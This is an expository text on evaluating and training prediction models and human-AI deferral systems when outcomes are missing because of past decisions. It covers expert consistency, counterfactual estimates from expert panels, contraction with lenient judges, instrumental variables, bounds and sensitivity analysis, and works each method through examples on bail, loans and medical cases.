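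The 2018 procedure provides another check, in which an analyst trains one model on decisions and another on known outcomes, then compares their predictions for cases that experts confidently turned away. If the outcome model rates those cases as risky, either it or the experts must be wrong. The comparison can't show which, because the outcome model is extrapolating to cases unlike those it learned from. On the real hotline calls, the two models largely agreed, which mildly supports the workers' judgment.

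### Consistent actions in a deferral system

Gao and colleagues used the same idea in an extension of their 2023 deferral method, for decisions with two possible actions and two possible rewards. Where experts always took one action, the extension assumes the other would have earned the lower reward. If a right decision scores +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, the untried action gets −0.5 instead of the 0 it would get from ordinary weighting.

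When expert agreement is used in place of missing outcomes, the error in the model's estimated reward is provably no larger than the loss from the experts' own mistakes on the cases where they agree, given correct propensities and unlimited data. If experts are consistently wrong on 4% of all cases, the estimate of the model's accuracy is off by at most 4 percentage points. Any such error favours the experts, because the model gets no credit for being right where they are all wrong.

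The table shows total reward on test cases, with and without the assumption that consistent experts are right. In the artificial data, experts always took the same action on 20% of cases.

| Data | Experts alone | Model alone | Model, with assumption | Joint team | Joint team, with assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, consistent actions always right | −994 | −699 | −661 | 131 | 1,723 |
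| Artificial, consistent actions wrong half the time | −2,509 | −676 | −680 | −207 | 608 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 36 | 92 | 152 | 85 | 146 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 2,739 | 2,780 | 2,808 | 2,779 | 2,819 |

The largest gain came on artificial data built to make the assumption true. The team also improved when half the consistent actions were wrong, although the standard errors there were around 300. On the tweets, the assumption helped the model, but deferring to people added nothing, since the team scored 146 and the model alone 152. On the photographs, the team was ahead by about 10 points out of roughly 3,000 possible.

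Real annotators were more accurate when their decisions were more predictable. They were right on 98% of the 463 tweets where the predicted chance of one decision was above 99%, and on 54% of the tweets where it was below 60%. But the reference labels for the tweets came from other annotators, who were unanimous on only 26% of the posts they labelled as hate speech. The high accuracy may therefore only mean that annotators who agree with one another also agree with other annotators. The most predictable answers were also almost always right on the photographs, which have more reliable labels.

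### Asking experts what would have happened

Researchers can ask experts to estimate a missing outcome instead of inferring it from experts' decisions. Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If recovery looks unlikely, doctors and families may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 patients who had died after such a withdrawal, or from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts at a time joined a video call, saw the patient's history, brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask questions. Each independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing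 one of seven answers from no chance to more than 50%. The reviews took the experts 1,032 hours in total.

All the experts put the chance below 1% for 518 patients (36%), and all put it at 1% or more for 227 (16%). They disagreed about the remaining 686 (48%). The threshold was 1% because medical professionals in an earlier survey considered it clinically relevant. With a threshold of 10%, experts disagreed about only 13% of patients, largely because few estimates were that high.

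*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, published in August 2026, used these estimates to train and score prediction models. Its 2,497 patients included 1,068 with known outcomes, of whom 68% recovered, and 1,429 with only expert estimates. The models received nine basic facts about each patient, such as age, heart rhythm and early response to pain. The researchers trained neural networks to minimise:

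loss = error on known outcomes + λ × average squared gap between predictions and the experts' mean estimates

A larger λ gives the experts more influence. Some versions also gave extra weight to patients known not to have recovered. The researchers scored patients with known and unknown outcomes separately. For known outcomes, they used AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). A lower Brier score is better. For unknown outcomes, they measured the average gap between the prediction and the experts' mean estimate.

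| Model and training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Neural network, moderate expert influence | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Neural network, strong expert influence | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |
| Decision trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 41 points |
| Decision trees, experts' mean estimates added | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
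| Decision trees, all other patients counted as not recovering | 0.873 | 0.193 | 14 points |

AUROC barely changes from row to row because it depends only on how a model ranks patients, but the predictions for patients without known outcomes differ greatly. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), an earlier study that used the same panel's estimates, also found that models with similar results on known outcomes could disagree about the other patients.

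Close agreement with experts is weak evidence that a model has learned what they know. Decision trees trained with every unknown outcome counted as a non-recovery came closer to the experts' estimates than trees trained on those estimates, because most of the estimates were near zero. Strong expert influence also lowered predictions for patients whom every expert had given at least a 1% chance of recovery. Predicting a 68% chance of recovery for every patient with a known outcome would give a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than the score of either expert-influenced network.

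However, some loss of accuracy on known outcomes may be unavoidable. The experts saw scans and other details that the models lacked, and doctors probably continued treatment for patients whose details looked more promising. Suppose 60% of patients with the same nine facts and known outcomes recover, while experts give an equal number of patients with those facts but unknown outcomes a 4% chance. If the experts are right, the best prediction for a new patient with those facts is 32%, which fits neither group. A model can therefore be less accurate on known outcomes because it is better suited to all the patients a hospital admits.

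### Estimates that nobody can check

That argument depends on the experts being right, and nobody can observe what would have happened to these patients. Elmer and colleagues ran two partial checks. They showed experts 34 cases again at least a year later, and the typical answer did not change. They also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The median estimate for the recovered patients was in the highest category, and no estimate was below the 25–50% category.

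The first check measures consistency, and a mistaken expert can be consistent. The second was fairly easy, because the experts saw information up to the patient's discharge. Neither tests the estimates that matter most, those below 1%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of patients with such estimates recover, doctors would have to continue treating around 300 of them and see no recoveries.

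The experts also knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their experience in a field where withdrawing treatment hides mistakes. Both could make their estimates too pessimistic. As with other expert labels, averaging the estimates would not remove an error that the experts shared. A hospital that used these estimates to score a deferral system would overrate doctors who shared the experts' pessimism.

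The estimates are more useful for testing how much a conclusion depends on the missing outcomes. If one system beats another with both the experts' lowest estimates and their highest, the choice of expert matters little, although all the experts could still be wrong. Outcomes from places where law or custom discourages withdrawing life support could provide an outside check, but Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

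## Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

A hospital that rarely withdraws life support learns what happens to patients whom another hospital would have stopped treating. Decision-makers within one institution can differ in the same way. If a court assigns defendants to judges at random, every judge gets about the same mix of people, even in characteristics that aren't recorded. A lenient judge then releases some defendants of the kind a strict judge jails, and the court learns what those defendants do after release.

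True lotteries are rare, so researchers look for courts and clinics where something unrelated to the case, such as a duty rota, determines who decides it. *Triage Score* (2026) lists this quasi-random assignment among the existing approaches to selective labels, along with staggered rollouts of algorithms and surveys. The approach does not need ignorability, so judges may act on anything they notice in the courtroom, as long as it did not influence which judge got the case. A hospital that sends its hardest patients to senior doctors breaks this condition.

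### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues designed contraction, the method they proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, to work even when unrecorded information influenced both the decisions and the outcomes. They tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. For bail, the steps are:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate and take all of that judge's cases.
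2. Rank the defendants whom this judge released by the model's risk score.
3. Move the riskiest of them from "released" to "jailed" until the release rate equals that of a stricter judge.
4. Count the failures (missed court dates, say) among those still released, and divide by all the lenient judge's cases.

Suppose a lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a stricter judge released 700 of another 1,000. To match the stricter judge's release rate, the model has to jail 300 of the lenient judge's defendants. The lenient judge already jailed 100, so the model jails the 200 it rates riskiest among the 900 released. If 90 of the remaining 700 failed, the model's failure rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%, compared with 120 out of 1,000, or 12%, for the stricter judge.

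The release rates must match because anyone can reduce failures by jailing more people. At equal release rates, each failure avoided corrects two decisions, because a person who would have failed is jailed and a person who would not have failed is released instead. The model's 3-point advantage in failures is therefore a 6-point advantage in accuracy, provided the two groups of defendants are equally risky.

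This calculation uses only observed outcomes, but the 9% reflects decisions by both the judge and the model. The lenient judge chose the first 100 people to jail, and the model chose the other 200. To attribute the 9% to the model alone, an analyst has to assume that it would have jailed those first 100 people too.

Suppose the model would have jailed only 60 of the 100 people the lenient judge jailed. It would then have had to jail 240 of the 900 people the judge released, instead of 200. If 10 of the extra 40 had failed, 80 failures would remain among the 660 still free. The 40 people the model would release from the judge's 100 could add anywhere from 0 to 40 failures, so the model's true failure rate across all 1,000 people lies between 8% and 12%. At worst, the model ties with the stricter judge. With more disagreement, or a less lenient judge, the range would soon be too wide to show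 whether the model does better than the stricter one.

Contraction also cannot evaluate a model that releases more than 90% of defendants, because no judge in the data did so, and it relies on one judge's cases. With 1,000 defendants on each side of the comparison, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The judge with the highest release rate may also have been assigned unusually harmless defendants by chance, which would make the model look better than it is. Pooling the cases of several lenient judges reduces both the standard error and the risk of this bias, but the starting release rate is somewhat lower.

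### Bail in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues used the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges in their New York data. In the version published in 2018, they simulated a court that jails as many people as the judges did but chooses them by predicted risk. Crime fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could keep crime at the same level and jail up to 41.9% fewer people. (The headline "crime" here is failure to appear in court, the one risk that New York law told judges to consider.)

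Unlike contraction, these simulations include releasing some defendants whom the judges jailed, as well as jailing some whom the judges released, whose outcomes are known. The researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved, which again requires assuming ignorability.

How much this matters depends on what the judges saw. Suppose the model jails 100 people with a 50% risk of failing and frees 100 whose records suggest a 10% risk. It appears to prevent 40 failures. But if the judges jailed the second group because of warning signs in the courtroom, and that group's real risk was 30%, the model prevents only 20. Contraction avoids this problem because it only adds people to the jailed group. It therefore supports the exact figures of 24.7% and 41.9% less firmly than it supports the claim that the algorithm chooses better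 than stricter judges do. The earlier finding that an algorithm imitating the judges did better than the judges themselves suggests their private impressions added little.

A judge could also look mistaken because the algorithm is designed to reduce a different outcome from the one the judge cares about most. For example, a judge who is most concerned about violence may sensibly release someone who often misses court dates but is never violent. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. So the judges were not accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less violence or smaller racial disparities. They may still have had aims that the data do not measure, such as keeping a defendant's children out of care.

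According to Chen, Li and Mao, Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi later applied the same idea to immigration detention, using quasi-random assignment to prisons with different release rates.

### Assignment as an instrument

Contraction evaluates a model that already exists. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the differences between decision-makers to train one. They treat the assignment as an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts a decision without otherwise being connected to the outcome. It has to meet three conditions, given the recorded features:

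- The decision-makers differ in how often they take the action that reveals the outcome.
- The assignment is unrelated to unrecorded information and to the true outcome.
- The decision-maker affects the recorded outcome only through the decision.

Random assignment ensures that the second condition holds. Chen and colleagues argue that the third holds automatically, because the true label and the decision together determine what appears in the records. This is right if each person has one true label, but doubtful if a lenient judge also orders released defendants to report to the police every week, since they may then behave differently from people released by another judge.

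The loan officer from the earlier example approved 450 of 500 low-risk applicants and 50 of 500 high-risk ones, with 85 defaults. Suppose the bank assigns another 1,000 such applications at random to a more lenient colleague. A simple estimate of the default rate in the whole pool divides the extra defaults by the extra approvals:

estimated default rate = (colleague's defaults − officer's defaults) / (colleague's approvals − officer's approvals)

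With more than two officers, the same idea becomes the covariance between the assignment and a recorded default, divided by the covariance between the assignment and approval. The table shows the result for two possible colleagues. The true default rate is 45%.

| Colleague | Low-risk approved | High-risk approved | Defaults | Estimated default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 10 points more of each group | 500 | 100 | 130 | 45 / 100 = 45% |
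| Approves mainly more high-risk applicants | 490 | 310 | 297 | 212 / 300 = 71% |

The formula measures the default rate among the additional applicants whom the colleague approves. In the first row, these are 50 low-risk and 50 high-risk people, the same mix as in the pool. In the second row, 260 of the 300 are high-risk.

Chen and colleagues prove that a further condition is necessary and sufficient for the formula to be correct. The unrecorded information that changes how much officers differ in their approvals must be uncorrelated with risk. This would be true if the records contained everything that predicts the outcome, if the officers' private reasons were unrelated to repayment, or if every officer used the private information in the same additive way, as in the first row. But lenient officers tend to be lenient about the doubtful cases, and Chen and colleagues consider such restrictions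 often implausible.

Without the extra condition, the records give a range. Each officer's cases set a floor (nobody the officer refused would have defaulted) and a ceiling (all of them would have). Because all the officers draw from the same pool, the true rate must satisfy every officer's limits at once:

lowest possible rate = the largest, over officers, of [share approved who defaulted]

highest possible rate = the smallest, over officers, of [share approved who defaulted + share refused]

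Both shares are out of all the officer's applications. The first officer's data alone give a range of 8.5% to 58.5%. Adding data from the colleague in the second row narrows the range to between 29.7% and 49.7%.

The analyst would have seen from this range that the earlier estimate of 17% was far too low. Even before calculating it, the analyst would have noticed that 37% of the colleague's approved loans defaulted, compared with 17% of the officer's. If ignorability held, the two rates would be the same, because the applicants looked identical and were assigned at random.

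If the default rate is d, the model that approves everyone is right on 1 − d of the applications and the officer on 0.33 + d, so the officer is more accurate whenever d is above 33.5%. Most but not all of the range for d is above 33.5%, so the range is not quite enough to rank the two.

To train a classifier from such ranges, Chen and colleagues choose the prediction with the smaller worst-case loss in accuracy. Suppose the default rate for some kind of applicant is between 40% and 80%. Predicting repayment could be up to 60 percentage points less accurate than predicting default (if 80% default), while predicting default could be at most 20 points less accurate than predicting repayment (if 40% do). They therefore train the classifier to predict default for these applicants and weight them by the difference, 40 points.

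Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,459 home loan applications with known outcomes. They simulated ten bank officers, assigned each application to one at random, and hid the outcomes of the applications the officers refused. The officers' decisions depended partly on information about repayment that the classifiers never received. Reweighting by recorded features did about as well as making no correction. The methods that used differences between the officers did better, and their advantage grew as the information the classifiers lacked became more influential.

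The version based on ranges beat the exact formula even in data built to make the formula valid. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the formula divides by the difference in approval rates, which is hard to estimate, and a small error in a small denominator changes the result a lot. However, their simulated officers followed simple rules and differed from one another in only one number.

### Modelling what the judges saw

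Another approach is to build a full statistical model of how judges decide. The model gives each judge a level of leniency and includes a factor, missing from the data, that affects both the decision and the outcome. The analyst fits the model to all the records and uses it to estimate what each jailed person would probably have done if released.

Among defendants with identical files, those jailed by a lenient judge are then riskier on average than those jailed by a strict one. Suppose these defendants' real risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and judges can read those risks perfectly. A judge who releases 90% of them jails only those with a risk above 90%, whose average risk is 95%. A judge who releases half jails everyone with a risk above 50%, whose average risk is 75%.

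In this example, 45% of the defendants released by the lenient judge fail, compared with 25% of those released by the strict judge. If the judges knew nothing beyond the file, both figures would be 50%. The analyst can use the size of the gap to estimate how strongly the missing factor influenced decisions.

Unlike contraction, this method uses every judge's cases, and it can evaluate a model that releases more people than any judge did. But no outcome data exist for the tenth of defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. The 95% depends on the assumption that risks are evenly spread, and a different distribution that fits the released defendants equally well would give a different number. The simplest models also let judges differ in leniency but assume that they all assess the missing factor equally well.

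### Decision-makers who differ in skill

That last assumption is the weakest point of the approach. A judge who releases many defendants may tolerate more risk, or may be bad at recognising it. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. Their data covered more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows.

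Chan and colleagues' model suggests that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm. A radiologist who is less skilled at telling sick patients from healthy ones therefore does best to diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence. Skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnoses. Radiologists with high and low diagnosis rates thus differ partly in skill, and Chan and colleagues warn that studies which use assignment as an instrument can be highly misleading if they ignore this difference.

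The formula can give an impossible result when decision-makers differ in skill. In a small example, two radiologists each get 1,000 patients at random, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and a follow-up test shows whether each patient they diagnose with pneumonia has it. The more skilled radiologist diagnoses 100 patients and is right about 90. The less skilled one diagnoses 200 and is right about 80. Dividing the extra pneumonia cases by the extra diagnoses gives −10/100, so the formula estimates that −10% of patients have pneumonia.

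An analyst can at least see that an impossible answer is wrong. If the skilled radiologist had been right about 85 patients and the other about 88, the formula would have given 3%, which looks reasonable but is less than a third of the true rate.

The ranges remain correct despite this problem because they don't depend on the assumption that the lenient decision-maker approves everyone the strict one does, plus others. In the first version of the example, they run from 9% to 88%, which includes the true 10% but is too wide to be of much use.

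Contraction is affected too. Suppose the lenient judge is unusually perceptive and jails 100 people, 60 of whom would have failed, whereas an average judge jailing 100 would have caught 40. The model then starts with a released group that has 20 fewer potential failures, so up to 2 points of its 3-point lead could be due to the judge.

Skill probably varies outside radiology too. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models doctors who treat suspected urinary tract infections. Each doctor receives a signal that equals the patient's true type plus random noise, and less noise means more skill. Some doctors look more thoroughly into a patient's history than others. All can use a dipstick, but not every practice has the equipment and training to examine urine under a microscope.

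For deferral, experts' skill matters more than their leniency. If experts differed only in leniency, a designer could get the same decisions by moving the model's threshold and would gain nothing by consulting a person. Consistent with this, Chan and colleagues found that improving radiologists' skill would do more good than giving them all the same guidelines.

### Telling skill from strictness

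In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack with an algorithm's predictions of risk. Doctors tested many patients whom the algorithm rated low-risk, and who rarely benefited from the tests, but left many high-risk patients untested. Being too cautious or too relaxed would lead to one of these mistakes but not both, so making both suggests that doctors have trouble judging who is at risk.

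High predicted risk is weak evidence that an untested patient should have been tested, because the doctor may have seen something reassuring. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to untested patients later, and some had serious heart problems or died. They also compared shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer, a difference that has little to do with which patients arrive. This natural experiment supported their conclusions. Their results are more useful for a deferral system than a ranking of models, because they identify kinds of patients for whom doctors' decisions are poor.

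The same logic applies to individual experts who can override an algorithm. A judge may override it because they have better information, or just because they want to jail more people. An analyst can distinguish these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 800 of every 1,000 defendants, 112 of whom would fail, and three judges who see its recommendations each release 700. The first judge's 700 include 90 failures, the second's 70 and the third's 110. All three totals are below the algorithm's 112, but the judges also released fewer defendants. If the algorithm had released only the 700 defendants it ranked safest, 90 would have failed. The first judge therefore added only strictness, the second added information, and the third would have done better to follow the algorithm's ranking.

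Only the second judge is a good candidate for deferred cases, but with 1,000 cases each, the standard error on that judge's 2-point lead is about 1.2 points. A court that picked the best of fifty judges on such figures would be selecting for luck as well as skill, and should check the choice on later cases. The judges also chose when to intervene, and a judge who knows which recommendations to distrust may do less well on cases that a deferral rule selects.

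### Scoring a deferral rule

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed contraction to compare a model working alone with people working alone. To score a human–AI team, an analyst has to apply contraction only to the cases the model does not defer, and use the experts' records for the rest.

Suppose a deferral rule leaves 700 of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants to the model and sends the other 300 to the court's stricter judges. The lenient judge released 650 of the 700, and the model removes the 90 riskiest from this group. For the other 300, the analyst looks at the stricter judges' decisions on similar defendants. The table shows the failures in each group, with the same number of people released regardless of who decides.

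| Cases | Number | Released | Failures if the model decides | Failures if the judges decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the model | 700 | 560 | 50 | 95 |
| Deferred | 300 | 140 | 40 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 90 | 120 |

The team has 50 + 25 = 75 failures, fewer than either the model or the judges alone. At a fixed release rate, the team is 3 points more accurate than the model and 9 points more than the judges. The initial comparison between the model and the stricter judge showed only that the model was better overall, so it would have given the court no reason to defer any cases.

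Evaluating the team requires more of the design than evaluating the model alone. Some judge must be lenient within each kind of case that the model keeps, and a high overall release rate is not enough. If the lenient judge had released only 500 of the 700 people whose cases the model keeps, nobody could score a model that releases 560 of them. But the team's score depends less on guesses about people whom the lenient judge jailed, because only 50 of those 100 are among the model's cases, and for the deferred ones the judges' failures are on record.

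The analyst also has to specify who will receive the deferred cases. If the court will send them to whichever judge is on duty, the judges' average record is the right one to use. If it will send them to particular judges, random assignment also helps, because each judge's past results on such cases are a fair sample of what that judge would do with any of them. But a single judge might have decided only 30 such cases. Even with 300 deferred cases for the judges together and 300 for the model, the 5-point difference between them (25 failures against 40) would have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

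Finally, these records come from judges who heard the full range of cases. Under deferral, they would hear only the difficult ones, perhaps with more time for each, and would know that a model had deferred them. We cannot tell from randomly assigned ordinary cases whether the judges would still release 140 of every 300, or still have only 25 failures.

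## Bounds when experts knew things the data do not show

Suppose the bank has only one loan officer, so it cannot compare lenient decisions with strict ones, and it never recorded the sign the officer relied on. Ignorability fails, and reweighting the records cannot show how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted. The bank can still derive the range of values for that number that are consistent with its data and assumptions, which economists call partial identification.

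Of the 1,000 applications, the officer approved 500, 85 of which ended in default. Let u be the number of the 500 refused applicants who would have defaulted. The officer is right about 415 approvals and u refusals. A model that approves everyone is right about the same 415 approvals and about the 500 − u refused applicants who would have repaid. Therefore:

officer's lead = [(415 + u) − (415 + 500 − u)] / 1,000 = (2u − 500) / 1,000

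The records are consistent with any u from 0 to 500, so the officer could be anywhere from 50 points behind the model to 50 points ahead.

The formula gives the default rate among refused applicants above which the officer is ahead. More than 250 of them, or 50%, would have to have defaulted if approved. Approved applicants defaulted at a rate of 17%, so to be ahead, the officer must have picked out people whose default rate was more than 33 points higher, although their files looked the same. The analyst who assumed ignorability took this difference to be zero, which put the officer 33 points behind.

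### A known overall rate

Suppose the bank learns from an outside source that 45% of all applicants would default. That makes 450 defaults, 85 of them among the approved, so u is 365 and the officer leads by 23 points. A rough figure can be enough to show that the officer leads. If the bank knows only that the rate is between 40% and 50%, the lead is between 13 and 33 points. Each point of error in the overall rate moves the lead by two points.

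Balachandar and colleagues use this idea in medicine, where outside figures are easier to find. Public health researchers estimate how common a disease is in the whole population, but nobody records how many rejected loan applicants would have defaulted. The study's data cover 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic records. Within ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, based on published cancer statistics. These figures imply a rate of about 1% among the women who had no mammogram.

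An overall rate is enough in the loan example only because all the applications look alike. With many kinds of case, it determines the average risk of the untested patients but not the risk for each kind, which a deferral rule needs. Balachandar and colleagues estimate these risks with a statistical model. A patient's risk depends on a weighted sum of recorded features plus one unrecorded factor, and the chance of a test rises with the risk. They also assume that some features affect testing only through risk. For example, they might assume that a tall and a short patient with the same risk of cancer are equally likely to be tested.

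In 200 simulated datasets, both constraints generally made the model's estimates more precise and more accurate. But the researchers generated the data from the same model they then fitted, so the tests cannot show how well the method works when risk follows a different pattern or when the overall rate comes from a population unlike the hospital's.

### Limits on what the officer could have known

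Without an outside figure, an analyst can assume a limit on how much the unrecorded information matters and see what range follows. This is called sensitivity analysis, and one form of it limits the outcomes. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy ask the analyst to state, for each kind of case, the smallest and largest plausible gap between the two default rates:

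smallest gap ≤ (default rate of the refused − default rate of the approved) ≤ largest gap

A gap of zero is ignorability. In the loan example, a gap anywhere from −17 to +83 points is no assumption at all.

A convenient assumption in between is a cap, usually written Γ (gamma), on how many times as often refused applicants default as approved ones. With a cap of 2, at most 34% of refused applicants would default, and the officer trails the model by at least 16 points. With a cap of 3, up to 51% would default, and the officer could be 1 point ahead. The true multiple is 4.3, so an analyst who chose a cap of 2 would confidently but wrongly report that the model is better.

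A substitute outcome, such as payments on other debts, can also provide the limits. Suppose that for 90% of approved applicants, whether they missed payments elsewhere matches whether they defaulted on the bank's loan, and that 65% of refused applicants missed payments elsewhere. If the match is equally good among the refused, it fails for 10% of them, so between 55% and 75% would have defaulted on the bank's loan. The officer then leads by 5 to 25 points.

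A second form of sensitivity analysis limits the decisions instead of the outcomes. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, compares the odds of approval (the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal) with and without the unrecorded information:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of approval given x and the unrecorded information) / (odds of approval given x) ≤ Γ

Analysts often let the potential outcome itself stand in for the unrecorded information. The officer approved half of all applications, so the overall odds of approval are 1. Of the 450 applicants who would default, the officer approved 85 and refused 365, so their odds of approval are 0.23, lower by a factor of 4.3. By Bayes' rule, this is the same 4.3 as before. If the odds of approval can shift by at most a factor of Γ in either direction, refused applicants would default between 1/Γ and Γ times as often as approved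 ones.

Rambachan and his co-authors prefer to place bounds on outcomes, because it is hard to reason about how hidden facts swayed a judge or a doctor. Often the decision also depends on more than one party, such as the bank and the applicant in lending.

A cap means little until the analyst says what it limits. The table gives three ways to describe the same officer:

| What the cap limits | Value at which officer and model tie | True value in the example |
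|---|---|---|
| Default rate of the refused minus that of the approved | 33 points | 56 points |
| Default rate of the refused divided by that of the approved | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Odds of default among the refused divided by odds among the approved | 4.9 | 13.2 |

Rambachan and his co-authors applied the second kind of cap to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. They compared a credit score built by assuming ignorability with one built by assuming only that applicants without a loan might default up to twice as often as similar borrowers. If the bank lent only to the safest third, the choice of score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. The accuracy of a benchmark score was also uncertain. Its AUROC was 0.637 under ignorability, but could be anywhere from 0.575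 to 0.705 under a cap of 1.5.

Some conclusions were less sensitive to violations of ignorability. Under ignorability, the benchmark's average squared error was 24.2% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest. That difference could disappear only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

In these analyses, the researchers also assumed that applicants without a loan were never safer than similar borrowers. This assumption is doubtful for applicants who turned the bank down because a competitor offered better terms.

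### Cases that both would refuse

Suppose the bank has a second model, with access to more data, that refuses 200 of the 500 applicants the officer refused and approves everyone else. One way to compare the officer with this model is to find the range of possible accuracy for each and subtract. Both could be right on 41.5% to 91.5% of applications, so this method again puts the officer's lead between −50 and +50 percentage points.

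That range is too wide. The officer and the model refuse the same 200 applicants, so they are right or wrong about them together, but a lead of −50 would require all 200 refusals to be mistakes for the officer and correct for the model. Only the other 300 refusals affect the officer's lead. If w of those applicants would have defaulted, the lead is (2w − 300)/1,000, which is between −30 and +30 points.

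Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, proved this cancellation for several performance measures. It works with any of the assumptions above, and with the ranges from comparing lenient and strict decision-makers. How much it helps depends on the measure. For accuracy, patients whom both policies refuse drop out entirely. For the share of sick patients whom a policy selects, they still affect the total number of sick patients, so the range shrinks less simply. For the share of selected patients who are sick, the cancellation doesn't help, because patients whom both policies refuse never enter the calculation.

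In one simulation, the difference between two policies in the share of sick patients selected remained certain up to Γ = 1.4 when each policy had a separate range, and up to Γ = 2.3 when the policies were compared directly.

The same reasoning applies to deferral. If the officer decides deferred cases as before, those cases cannot affect a comparison between the team and the officer alone. Suppose a deferral rule sends the officer 180 of the 300 disputed applications. The team and the officer then differ on only the other 120 unlabelled cases, and the range is 12 points either way. The team differs from the model on the 180 deferred cases, so that range is 18 points either way. The bank can therefore compare a cautious deferral system more precisely with its current practice than with full automation.

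Guerdan and colleagues used their method to test whether an algorithm would do better alone in the care programme mentioned earlier, where doctors chose patients with the help of its risk score. They used a synthetic version of about 48,000 patient records, which preserves the averages and correlations of the originals. Only about 1% of the patients were enrolled, which made the ranges too wide to be useful. The researchers therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 of the others at random, which raised the enrolment rate in the sample to 18%.

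They set Γ at 1.2 and measured how often each policy was right about the patients it turned away. In the direct comparison, the algorithm alone did worse than the doctors with the algorithm in every group except White patients under 65. With separate ranges, the difference was clear only for patients aged 65 and over. The algorithm alone also had a higher expected loss if missing a sick patient was weighted ten times as heavily as enrolling a healthy one.

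The application shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence about the programme, and the researchers do not present it as conclusive. The result depends on changing the enrolment rate and on a strict cap of Γ = 1.2. Under that cap, patients whom the doctors turned away could be at most 20% more likely, or 17% less likely, to have the outcome than enrolled patients with the same records. The true difference may well be larger, because doctors also learn about patients by talking to them.

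### Conclusions that need no cap

Liu and colleagues study what an analyst can prove without assuming any limit on the unrecorded information. They ask whether an existing rule is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier". A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves accuracy for one group, accuracy for the other group, or fairness without making another of these three worse. They measure fairness by the gap between the groups' approval rates.

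Their test favors the existing rule as much as possible by filling in each missing label with the rule's own decision, so that the rule is never wrong about an unlabelled case. If another rule still does better, no set of missing labels could make the existing rule the best one. The researchers then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

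Suppose the bank received 100 applications of one kind and approved 80, of which 56 defaulted. A model that approves all such applicants is wrong about at least 56 of them, even if the other 20 would all have repaid, so refusing them all would be more accurate. The test can therefore detect a flaw in a model only where past decision-makers often took the action that reveals the outcome. In the main loan example, the 85 known defaults among 1,000 applications are too few to show a flaw in a model that approves everyone.

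The test also compares only rules that use the recorded features. It can show that a bank should replace its model, but not whether the bank should defer to an officer who sees more than the model does. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 draft presents the theory but does not yet apply it to real data.

### Training a deferral system against the worst case

Gao and colleagues' deferral method reweights past decisions to estimate the model's results, but the weights are wrong if the experts used unrecorded information. In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, Gao and Yin (2023) keep this structure but train the system against the least favourable weights that a cap allows.

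The weight W on a past case is 1 divided by the propensity of the action taken, so W − 1 is the odds against that action. If V is the weight estimated from the recorded features, the marginal sensitivity model allows:

1 + (V − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(V − 1)

An action with an estimated propensity of 50% has V = 2. With Γ = 4, its true propensity can range from 20% to 80%, so its true weight can be anything from 1.25 to 5.

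Gao and Yin score outcomes as risks, so lower numbers are better. They choose the model and the deferral rule that minimise:

worst-case regret = the largest value, over all allowed weights, of { average of g(x) × (Y + C) + sum over actions t of the weighted average of [ (1 − g(x)) × π(t|x) − b(t|x) ] × Y }

Each weighted average covers the past cases that received action t, and Y is the recorded risk. As before, C is the expert's cost, g(x) is the chance of deferral, and π represents the model's choices. The new term, b(t|x), describes a baseline policy that the team should beat, such as never treating anyone.

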